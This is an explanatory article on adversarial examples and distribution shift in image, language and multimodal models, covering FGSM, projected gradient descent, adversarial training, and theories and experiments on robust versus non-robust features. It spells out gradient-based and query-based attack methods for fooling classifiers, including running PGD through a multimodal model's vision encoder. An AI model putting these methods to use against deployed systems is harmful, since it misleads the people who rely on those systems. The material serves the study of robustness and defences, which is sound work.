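# How language and multimodal models respond to adversarial and distribution-shifted inputs

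## Adversarial perturbations, distribution shift and features

An image classifier takes the colour values of a picture and returns a label such as "panda" or "bus". Training adjusts millions of numbers, called the model's weights, until its labels agree with those that people gave to a large set of example pictures. The classifier then does well on new pictures that resemble the examples. But someone who knows the weights can usually alter a picture it had labelled correctly, often too slightly to notice, so that it gives a wrong label. This is an adversarial perturbation, a change to an input, within a set limit, that an attacker chooses to make the model err. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed each colour value in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and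 the classifier GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon.

Models also fail without an attacker. A classifier trained on clear photographs is less accurate on foggy or blurred ones. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. Both kinds of failure occur in language models, which read and produce text, and in multimodal models, which also take images.

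### Budgets, norms and what people can see

A colour image stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide these by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the most an attacker may change any one value. Under the common budget of 8/255, a red value of 120 on the original scale can become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker may change every value at once, and a 224-by-224-pixel image has 150,528 of them.

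The size of a perturbation is measured with a norm, and a robustness figure means little unless both the norm and the budget are stated. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three widely used norms. The L0 norm counts the altered pixels, regardless of how much each one changed. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between two images, treated as points in a space with one dimension per colour value. It can stay small when many pixels each change a little. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, and the 8/255 limit applies to this norm.

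Papers often call changes of this size imperceptible, but this is an assumption about people that the mathematics doesn't guarantee. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no norm perfectly measures how similar two images look. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) tested the assumption on human subjects, who almost always missed the smallest perturbations but noticed larger ones fairly often.

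A worse problem is that the change may alter what the picture shows, in which case a model that changes its answer may be right. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) tested this by altering handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small grey images, and asking people to read them. An automated method with an L∞ budget of 0.3 changed the digit that people read in 21% of cases, and editing by hand with a budget of 0.4 changed it in 88%. Those budgets are roughly ten times 8/255, and the images are almost pure black and white, so the result does not carry over to photographs. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports the same problem at 8/255, with a picture of a house that both the model and human observers took for a road after the attack. It gives only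 a few examples, all from tiny images, and describes its measurements as preliminary. The convention that a change of 8/255 preserves what a picture shows probably holds for larger pictures, but it should be checked more often.

### How an attacker finds a perturbation

A model's loss is a number that is high when its output is far from the correct answer. Training computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how fast the loss rises or falls as each weight changes, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the input image, and adjust the image's colour values to raise the loss.

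Goodfellow and colleagues did this in a single step, which they named the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights and L the loss. The sign keeps only the direction in which each value should move, and every value then moves by the full budget. The paper also offers an explanation of why such small changes are enough. If part of the model multiplies each of n input values by a weight of average size m and adds up the results, moving every input by ε in the direction its weight favours moves the sum by ε·m·n. The effect therefore grows with the number of values in the image, while the budget stays the same. With 150,528 values, weights that all have size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the sum moves by about 47. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, and would typically move it by about 0.12.

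One step is crude, because the gradient at the starting image is a poor guide further out. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of both attack and defence, takes many small steps instead:

1. Start from a random point inside the budget around the original image.
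2. Run the model on the current image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
3. Move each value a small distance α, often 2/255, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: bring any value that has left the budget back to the nearest permitted one. Values must also stay between 0 and 255, a rule that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives for the one-step method too.
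5. Go back to the second step, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, each round computes

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) )

Take the red value of 120 again, and suppose the random start puts it at 117 and the gradient keeps pointing up. It goes to 119, 121 and so on to 127. The next step would reach 129, the projection returns it to 128, and there it stays. (The method is called "descent" although the loss climbs, because it descends on the negative of the loss.)

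PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation in the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better, and the result is decent evidence for this but not proof. Robust accuracy, the share of right answers under a stated attack, is therefore an upper limit on accuracy under the worst perturbation, because a better attack could lower it. Clean accuracy, the share of right answers on unaltered inputs, doesn't depend on the strength of an attack.

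### The attacker's aim and access

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, so it raises the loss on the correct label y. A targeted attack must produce one particular answer t, so it lowers the loss on t. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives one-step formulas for both, and the targeted one replaces y with t and the plus sign with a minus. Targeted attacks are harder. For example, it is easier to make a model mislabel a panda than to make it label the panda as a fire engine. With a language model, the target may be a whole sentence.

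PGD uses the gradient, which can't be computed directly without the model's weights. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker can send queries but knows little or nothing else about it. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the model's design but not its weights. If a black-box system returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and observing how the scores change. If it returns only a label, the attacker can still use queries to trace the boundary where the label changes. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

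An attacker can also avoid querying the target model by training a substitute model, running PGD on it, and sending the resulting input to the target. If the attack works on the target, it is said to transfer.

A defence can also appear to work in testing because it hides the gradient from a standard attack without removing the weakness. Researchers therefore use adaptive attacks, which they design with full knowledge of the defence. NIST cites one group that broke 13 published defences this way.

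### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train on the attacker's output. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a single objective:

minimise over θ the average, over examples (x, y), of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of perturbations within the budget. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. The trainer runs PGD on each image in a batch against the current weights, keeps the correct labels, and updates the weights on the altered images. With seven PGD steps per image, this takes roughly eight times the computation of ordinary training. The one-step attack takes less computation but is a poor substitute at large budgets. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on it learned to handle the narrow range of perturbations it produces but had no resistance to PGD.

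Their main test on photographs used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the hardened network had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. The same design reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. So in 2017 the defence lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about eight points and still failed on more than half of the attacked ones. The experiment also measured how much access to the network's weights helps an attacker. Seven steps of PGD using the network's own weights reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. Perturbations from a separately trained hardened copy reduced it to 64.2%, and those from a copy with ordinary training reduced it only to 86.0%.

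### Average case and worst case

For distribution shift there is no opponent to model, so researchers measure an average. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of damage to test images, among them snow, fog, motion blur and the artefacts of JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. With f for the classifier and c for a corruption, the two quantities are:

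corruption robustness = average over c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

adversarial robustness = P( f(x + δ) = y for every δ within the budget )

(Hendrycks and Dietterich put a minimum over δ outside the probability in the second formula, which read literally means one perturbation for all images. PGD picks a fresh one for each.)

Robustness to adversarial perturbations and robustness to non-adversarial ones can differ greatly on the same data. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added random noise to MNIST digits until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Failure on one measure also does not imply failure on the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence which attackers had already bypassed still made a classifier noticeably more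 robust to common, non-adversarial disturbances.

The worst-case measure depends on how well the attacker searched. The average measure depends on which corruptions the testers included and on weights that stand in for their unknown real-world frequencies. Models with higher clean accuracy also tend to do better under shift, and a later measure, effective robustness, corrects for this.

### Images as vectors, text as tokens

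Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model receives these tokens rather than letters and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Its layers transform the vectors to produce a probability for every possible next token.

Most multimodal models add a vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors for the language model. In a common design, the encoder cuts the image into square patches. With patches 14 pixels a side, an image 224 pixels square gives 256 of them. The encoder multiplies the colour values in each patch by learned weights to get one vector per patch, then passes all the vectors through layers in which each can draw on the others. A small connecting network converts the results into the form the language model uses for its own tokens, and the language model processes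 them alongside the vectors of the user's text. Every operation from pixel to answer in this design is differentiable, so an attacker with the weights can compute how each colour value affects the loss on a whole written reply and run PGD as before.

Text has no counterpart to the 8/255 limit for images, because a token can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's red value can go from 120 to 121. The smallest possible edit swaps, adds or deletes a character or a token, and a reader can see it. An attacker can still compute a gradient with respect to a token's vector, but a step along it usually lands on a point that matches no token, so the attacker has to search among whole replacements. Researchers instead limit the number of edits, or require that the meaning stay the same, as NIST notes for attacks on text, which again depends on how people judge the input.

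### Early history and the open question

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep networks. NIST traces them to theoretical work in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep networks were also vulnerable and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest L2 change that would produce a chosen label, and found one for every image they tried. More surprisingly, the changes transferred between networks with different designs, and even between networks trained on separate halves of the data. Transfer was very uneven, and on MNIST, examples built for one model gave other models error rates from 2% to 87%. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues made the attack fast enough to use during training. Training on these examples cut one network's error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues followed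 in 2017 with projected gradient descent (PGD) and the min-max objective.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier that fails in this way has not learned the concept behind the label, and compared it to a Potemkin village, convincing only on the usual kinds of input. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed nearly the opposite in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use any feature, meaning any function of the input that gives evidence for an answer. An animal's ears are one such feature, and a faint texture that no person would notice may be another. The texture may predict the label just as well until an attacker reverses it, and Ilyas and colleagues call this kind of signal a non-robust feature. On their view, two separately trained networks share weaknesses because they found the same patterns in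 the data.

The alternative is a model-specific fault, a weakness of one trained network that reflects no pattern in the data. Better training could in principle remove such a fault without reducing accuracy on clean inputs, whereas a model that gives up a predictive signal should lose some of that accuracy. The phrase "no person would notice" also needs qualifying. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), people who saw images only briefly made more mistakes on those with perturbations designed to fool networks. Ilyas and colleagues allow that some failures are errors of the model and others are correct use of signals that people do not see, but how many failures each accounts for remains an open question.

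## Theories of why a useful signal can be fragile

The claim that attackers exploit real patterns in the data is hard to test without defining what a pattern is, when it is useful and when it is fragile. Ilyas and colleagues supplied definitions that researchers still use and dispute. Theorists have also designed small artificial data sets for which they can prove what a classifier will learn and how an attacker will defeat it.

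### Useful features and robustly useful features

Take a task with two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f turns an input x into a number, such as a score for how furry an animal looks. Ilyas and colleagues rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, so that features can be compared. They call f ρ-useful (rho-useful), for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

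where E is the average over the data. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature points to the right class. An average of 1 means that the feature always equals the label, and 0 means that it carries no evidence of this kind. A feature with a negative average becomes useful when its sign is flipped.

The feature is γ-robustly useful (gamma), for some γ above zero, if

E[ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

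A feature is useful but non-robust if its usefulness is clearly above zero, but its average is negative when each input gets its own worst perturbation δ. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends this idea to many classes. A feature for class c is non-robust if a small perturbation makes it correlate with some other class instead.

The classifier in this framework multiplies each feature by a weight w, adds the results and a constant b, and predicts the sign of the total. The simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider is

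L = −E[ y · (b + Σ w · f(x)) ]

With balanced classes the constant averages out, which leaves −Σ w · E[ y · f(x) ], so each feature affects the loss only through its usefulness. Suppose two features both have a usefulness of 0.9, and an attack would reduce one to 0.8 and the other to −0.9. They contribute equally to the loss, so training does not favour the safer one. Practical losses are more complicated, but ordinary training also computes them on unaltered inputs, which contain no information about what an attacker could do. Adversarial training does penalise features that an attacker can reverse.

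A feature that is useful on average can still mislead a model on particular images, even with no attacker present. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports a set of ordinary test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features. It also cites a 2023 argument that these features are useful only under supervised training (training on labelled examples). If that is right, this account applies less to models trained in other ways.

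### Ten thousand weak inputs and one strong one

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple statistical example. Each data point has a label y, which is either +1 or −1, and 10,000 weak inputs. Each weak input is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1, so its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Each data point also has one strong input, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise.

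Averaging the weak inputs divides their noise by 100, the square root of 10,000. The average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label y 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every input by up to 0.06 can shift each weak input by that amount against the label. The mean of the average then becomes −0.03y, and its sign is correct only 0.1% of the time. The same attack moves the strong input from 1 to 0.94, or from −1 to −0.94, which doesn't change its sign.

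| Feature | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Usefulness, unaltered | Usefulness, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weak input | 51.2% | 48.8% | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average of all weak inputs | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.95 | −0.95 |
| Strong input | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.84 |

(The last two columns apply the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues after rescaling each feature to unit variance.)

The average is slightly more useful than the strong input, so training only for accuracy will favor it. Using both doesn't help much against the attack. The most accurate possible rule for this data, which weights the strong input optimally, is about 99.95% accurate on unaltered inputs but about 0.6% accurate after the same shift.

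Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit on the robust accuracy of any classifier in this setting. Let η be the mean of the weak inputs (0.03 here) and p the reliability of the strong one (0.95). A classifier that errs on a share e of unaltered inputs has a robust accuracy of at most e · p/(1 − p) against an attacker with a budget of 2η or more. With p = 0.95 the limit is 19e, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

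The factor of 19 comes from pairs of examples that a classifier can't tell apart. After the attack, the weak inputs of one class have exactly the distribution they normally have in the other. An attacked example whose strong input is right therefore looks just like an unaltered example of the opposite class whose strong input is wrong. A classifier has to give both the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. The first kind makes up 95% of attacked examples and the second makes up 5% of unaltered ones, so each percentage point of clean accuracy gained on the second kind lowers accuracy under attack by 19 points.

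More training data would not change this, because the conflict is in the distribution itself. The example also reproduces transfer, since the same shift fools every classifier that relies on the weak inputs. Adversarial training has to make the classifier rely on the strong input instead. When the weak inputs have slightly larger means, of at least 0.04, a standard linear method (a support vector machine) exceeds 99% accuracy on clean inputs but falls below 1% under attack. The same method trained on the adversarial loss relies on the strong input and reaches 95% accuracy both on clean inputs and under attack.

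Experiments on real data give this theory some support. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier put weight even on weakly correlated features, while a robust one gave no weight to features below a correlation threshold. Ordinary training on only the better-correlated features also produced a robust classifier, and adding the other features raised accuracy but lowered robustness. But MNIST is a very easy task, and the theorem assumes that no rule is both highly accurate and robust. People recognise photographs well and hardly notice an 8/255 change, which suggests that such a rule does exist for many photographs. Tsipras and colleagues anticipate this objection, noting that people score below models on some benchmarks and that a model may depend on fragile features even where a robust and accurate rule exists.

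### The data's geometry and the attacker's norm

In the example above the attacker wins because many small shifts add up. Ilyas and colleagues also studied a model in which the directions of the data matter. The two classes are clouds of points with bell-curve (Gaussian) distributions, centred on μ\* and −μ\*. Both have the same covariance matrix Σ\*, which records how widely the points spread in each direction. The learner estimates a centre μ and a covariance Σ by maximum likelihood, that is, it picks the values that make the observed data most probable. It then predicts

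sign( xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ )

The inverse Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the data vary little, because even a small displacement there is strong evidence. In effect, the learner measures distance in units of the data's spread (the Mahalanobis distance). The attacker's limit is set in the L2 norm, which treats all directions equally. If one input has a variance of 0.01, a shift of 0.3 in that input has an L2 length of only 0.3, but it is three standard deviations under the classifier's measure. A direction like this is a non-robust feature, and the vulnerability comes from the mismatch between the two distance measures.

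Their Theorem 1 puts a number on the mismatch. In place of a fixed budget, the attacker pays a price C for the size of the perturbation, so a high C means a weak attacker. For d inputs, the attack adds this much to the loss of the ordinarily trained learner:

added loss = tr[ ( I + (C · Σ\* − I)⁻¹ )² ] − d

Here I is the identity matrix and tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the covariance is diagonal, a direction with variance v contributes (1 + 1/(Cv − 1))² − 1.

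If C = 2 and two inputs both have variance 1, so that Σ\* = diag(1, 1), each contributes 2² − 1 = 3 to the added loss, for a total of 6. If the total variance stays at 2 but is divided unequally, as diag(0.6, 1.4), the input with variance 0.6 contributes 6² − 1 = 35 and the other about 1.4, for a total of about 36.4. For any fixed total variance, the added loss is smallest when every direction has the same variance, because the data's geometry then matches the attacker's norm.

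The gap between 6 and 36.4 is this large because C = 2 is near the smallest penalty for which the formula works. C must exceed 1 divided by the smallest variance, or about 1.67 here, and the added loss grows without limit as C approaches that value. At C = 10, the same two covariances give added losses of about 0.47 and 0.60. The published proof omits a factor of one half from the likelihood. Including it would change the values at C = 2 to 3 and about 18.2. The proof also uses the solution for a penalty on the squared length of the perturbation, although the theorem penalizes the length itself. Neither error affects which covariance is more vulnerable.

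A more serious limitation is that the formula doesn't contain μ\*, so the added loss is the same however far apart the classes are. This loss measures how improbable the attacker can make a point under its own class, which is related to whether the point gets a wrong label but not equivalent to it. Theorem 1 therefore gives good support for the idea of a mismatch but little information about error rates.

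Theorem 2 describes what robust training learns in this setting. The learned centre is still the true one, but the learned covariance becomes

Σᵣ = ½Σ\* + (1/λ) · I + √( (1/λ)Σ\* + ¼Σ\*² )

where λ falls as the attacker's budget grows. With no attacker, λ is infinite and the formula returns Σ\*. As λ falls, the identity matrix counts for more and the learned spread becomes more even. For diag(0.6, 1.4) and λ = 2, the learned variances are about 1.42 and 2.29, so the ratio between them falls from 2.33 to 1.61. The classifier treats the low-variance input as noisier than it really is and gives it less weight. Ilyas and colleagues describe this as a prior, an assumption imposed on the learner regardless of the data, that small L2 changes should not matter. They prove it only for budgets below some threshold, and for a slightly relaxed attacker that matches the real one as the number of inputs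 grows.

Their Theorem 3 concerns the classifier's gradient, which shows how each input affects the answer. Robust training reduces the largest possible angle, across all possible centres, between this gradient and the line joining the two class centres. With the numbers above, that angle falls from about 24 degrees to about 13. This fits what Tsipras and colleagues observed, that the gradients of robust models look more meaningful to people.

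Non-robust features can create a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but they don't always. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) attributes the whole trade-off in the models it studies to these features, and leaves open how to identify them and what could replace them. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-input example in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust boundary exists even though one input is fragile. Ordinary training misses this boundary because the fragile input is also predictive, but robust training finds it.

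Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, work out when each case applies for linear classifiers. They give the data, the attack and the defence separate geometries, divide the inputs into blocks that differ in usefulness and robustness, and calculate the exact errors in the limit of many inputs and many examples. They find that defending only some of the directions lowers accuracy. With a single type of feature and plentiful data, every form of adversarial training performs the same, so the effect depends on differences between features.

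### What gradient descent learns first

Real networks aren't linear, and many different settings of their weights fit the training data. Theorists therefore also ask which of these settings training reaches. Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, presented at the ICLR conference, answer this for a simplified picture made of patches. Each class has one robust feature and one non-robust feature, and every patch contains one of the two plus noise. The proof needs two assumptions:

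- Robust features are strong. An ear or a trunk stands out clearly in its patch, while a non-robust feature is about as faint as the noise and no larger than the attacker's budget.
- Non-robust features are dense. They fill so many patches that the sum of their strengths, each raised to a power τ of at least 3, far exceeds the same sum for the robust features.

A two-layer network starts from small random weights. Early in training, each feature's weight grows at a rate set by the sum, over all patches, of the feature's strength raised to a power. The dense feature is faint in any single patch, but its sum is larger, so its weight grows faster. The network soon uses this feature to classify the training pictures correctly, the loss flattens, and learning nearly stops before the robust feature's weight has grown much. Li and Li prove that as the dimension of the patches increases, clean error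 approaches zero and error under attack approaches 100%. The attack replaces the true class's faint pattern with another class's. It does not use the network's weights, so it would transfer to other networks.

Adversarial training begins the same way, but once the network has partly learned the dense feature, the attacker can cancel it, and it stops growing. The attacker can remove only a small fraction of the strong feature, so that feature keeps growing until it dominates, and the error under attack approaches zero. In a simulation with one robust patch and 15 non-robust ones, the change came after about 150 passes through the training data. Before then, clean accuracy was perfect and robust accuracy was zero.

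The density assumption is demanding. Because τ is at least 3, a robust feature ten times as strong as the non-robust one requires well over a thousand non-robust patches for every robust patch. In the simulation the robust feature is only twice as strong, so the two sums are 8 and 15. It is unclear whether photographs meet this condition. Li and Li argue that recognisable parts occupy few patches and that the rest look like noise, which is plausible but is not a measurement.

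They also tested deeper networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The networks mostly learned non-robust features under standard training and robust ones under adversarial training. The test is partly circular because it defines non-robust features by what a network with standard training responds to, so other networks with standard training should respond to them too.

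I don't think the proof alone establishes much about large models, since it covers only two layers, orthogonal features and a one-step attack. Li and Li leave deep networks and PGD to future work. A modern vision encoder has many more layers and combines information between patches. The mechanism in the proof could operate there, but only experiments on such models can show whether it does. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes another mechanism, in which adversarial training drops non-robust features partly because they interfere with others in the same layer.

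Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, use similar tools but attribute fragility to how the network learns, since their data contain enough robust features. The data form k separate clusters, some belonging to one class and the rest to the other. Each cluster's centre is a robust feature, and a network with one neuron per cluster would be both accurate and robust. Gradient descent instead gives each neuron roughly the average of the centres in its class, and a perturbation directed against that average defeats the network. This perturbation is smaller than the best network could withstand by a factor of about √k, or about 10 with 100 clusters. If the labels name the cluster instead of only the class, the same training finds a robust solution. Finer labels also helped in tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

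### Is the definition empty?

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objects that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous, because every data distribution has non-robust features under it. The definition allows any function to be a feature. Given a robust feature f, one can define a second function that equals f on every input the data distribution can produce and returns the opposite value on all other inputs. The two functions are equally useful, but a slightly perturbed image is almost never one that the distribution would produce, so an attacker can reverse the second function's value at will. The second function therefore meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature but reveals nothing about the data.

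This seems right about the definition as written. The natural fix is to count as features only the functions that a given kind of network would learn. But then whether a feature exists depends on the network and its training as well as on the data, which is what Nakkiran objects to. The worked example and the two-Gaussian model are unaffected because their fragile features are plain sums of the inputs.

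Nakkiran also describes data with no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Colour values range from about −1 to 1, and a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per value. After a deep network had trained on 10,000 of these images and fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust after one epoch and became fragile later, while it was memorising the wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues replied that fixing such faults would leave the useful but fragile features in place. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the related criticism that the theory doesn't address adversarial inputs that make no direct use of these features.

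*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) found a narrower gap. For a linear feature, usefulness under attack equals ordinary usefulness minus a penalty that grows with the attack budget. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one gives a feature that is both useful and fragile. For instance, the strong input from the worked example has a usefulness of 0.90. It can be mixed with an unrelated feature that has zero usefulness and that an attacker can move by 2. After rescaling, the mixture has a usefulness of 0.64, which falls to −0.82 under attack. The mixture meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although its only predictive part is robust.

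Ilyas and colleagues accept this in their paper, writing that their framework doesn't necessarily capture the intuitive idea of non-robust features and that their experiments show something stronger than their definitions can express. In the key experiment, they perturbed training images towards a new class and labelled them with that class. Networks trained on those images still worked on ordinary ones, which would not have happened if the fragile part of each feature had been useless. The case for useful non-robust features in photographs therefore rests more on the experiments than on the formal framework.

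Goh also looked for such features directly, using a linear analysis of CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs. No single direction in the data was clearly both useful and fragile, but combining many weak, fragile directions produced one that was, much as in the worked example.

### Proofs and predictions

These theorems can all be true because they concern different data. A proof can show that fragility may follow from accuracy alone, even with unlimited data and no mistake in training. This refutes the view that every adversarial perturbation exploits a fault that better training could remove without reducing accuracy. But a proof can't show whether photographs are more like data with 10,000 weak inputs, separate clusters, or black and white squares with some wrong labels.

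The theories make different predictions that experiments can test. If the worked example represents real networks well, separately trained networks should share weaknesses, and removing the fragile signals should lower clean accuracy. If feature averaging is the main cause, more detailed labels should improve robustness without lowering clean accuracy. If networks become fragile by memorising wrong labels, stopping training early or correcting the labels should help, and attacks should be more specific to each network. Several of these causes may well operate in the same model.

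The proofs are less informative about language models because they all assume small, continuous changes to the input. The definitions still apply to text, since the permitted changes can be any set of edits, but the calculations about norms and variances don't.

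## Experiments that rebuild or relabel the training data

Researchers can't delete a single feature from a photograph, so they have to test indirectly which features a network uses. Ilyas and colleagues used one trained network to alter the training images for a second one. In their first experiment, the altered images keep mainly the features that a robust network uses. In their second, the fragile features are meant to be the only ones that agree with the labels. In both experiments, they tested the second network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

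The experiments used CIFAR-10 and restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet that has larger images than CIFAR-10 and nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect. Most of the networks were ResNet-50s, a common 50-layer design. Perturbations were limited to an L2 length of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for restricted ImageNet, with colour values running from 0 to 1. A perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each colour value by about 2.3/255.

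### Images rebuilt from a robust network

The first experiment has five steps:

1. Train a network adversarially on the original images. Its next-to-last layer turns an image x into a list of numbers g(x), and the last layer computes the label from weighted sums of them. These numbers are the features that the network uses.
2. Take a training image x with label y, and pick another training image at random, whatever its label.
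3. Change the colour values of this second image by gradient descent to minimise ‖g(xᵣ) − g(x)‖₂, the distance between its features and those of x. For CIFAR-10 this takes 1,000 steps.
4. Store the result xᵣ with the label y, and repeat for every training image.
5. Train a new network on the stored images in the ordinary way, and test it on the original test images.

The rebuilding starts from a random image so that features other than the robust network's are useless for predicting the label. If x is a dog, the starting image might be a truck or a frog. Across the whole set, whatever remains of the starting image is unrelated to the label, so the new network gains nothing by relying on it. This assumes that matching the robust network's features doesn't change the others, which is hard to check.

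| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Attacked, budget 0.25 | Attacked, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Images rebuilt from the robust network, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Images rebuilt from an ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

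The network in the third row was trained without adversarial examples, yet it resisted small attacks about half the time. In the control, shown in the fourth row, rebuilding images from an ordinary network gave no robustness, so the procedure alone doesn't explain the gain. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the new network had a different design from the old one, so the images don't simply encode the old network's weights. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps of PGD, lowered the accuracy by no more than two points.

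Researchers had blamed adversarial vulnerability on particular parts of standard training, such as the optimiser or the network design. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, a set of replies to critics, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) also conclude that none of these parts is enough to cause the vulnerability on every data set, because all of them were present here and the network still became partly robust.

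Some of the gap between 21.9% and 70.9% arises because the rebuilt images do not look like ordinary ones. At a budget of 0.25, a network trained on the rebuilt images had a robust accuracy of 77.3% on its own training images, 62.5% on new rebuilt images and 48.3% on ordinary test images.

Later measurements are less favourable. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, used AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks, and measured robust accuracy of 18.9% at the 0.5 budget and about 12% at an L∞ budget of 4/255. Training without the routine random flips and crops of the images lowered the first figure to 8.2%. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the experiment and reports 42.2% at 3/255 but 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. It attributes the gap to non-robust features that remain in the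 rebuilt images. The first experiment is good evidence that changing the data alone can give some robustness to very small perturbations, but poor evidence that training on robust features is enough to make a network robust.

### A dog relabelled as a cat

The second experiment drops the robust network and asks whether fragile features are enough to classify photographs:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
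2. For each training image, choose a target class t. In the random version, every class is equally likely. In the fixed version, the target is always the next class in the list.
3. Run 100 steps of targeted PGD within the budget, so that the network labels the image t.
4. Store the altered image with the label t, and discard the true label.
5. Train a new network from random weights on these images only, and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

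In the fixed version, each image's target is the next class in the paper's list, so a photograph of a dog from restricted ImageNet has the target "cat". PGD changes the photograph's colour values slightly until the first network labels it "cat", though a person still sees a dog. The altered photograph goes into the new training set labelled "cat", as does every other dog, and anyone who looked through the set would conclude that all its labels were wrong.

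The second network could learn to predict "cat" from either the dog's shape and coat, since every dog now has that label, or the faint pattern that PGD added. Given an unaltered photograph of a cat, a network that had learned visible shapes would predict "frog", the label that cats had in training, while one that had learned the faint pattern would predict "cat", but only if real cats have the pattern too. If PGD had just exploited a fault of the first network, real cats would not have the pattern, and learning it would be useless on the test images.

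| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Ilyas and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images collected by other researchers. Accuracy was 55% for random targets and 44% for fixed ones, compared with 10% for guessing, so the patterns also hold outside the much-used original test set.

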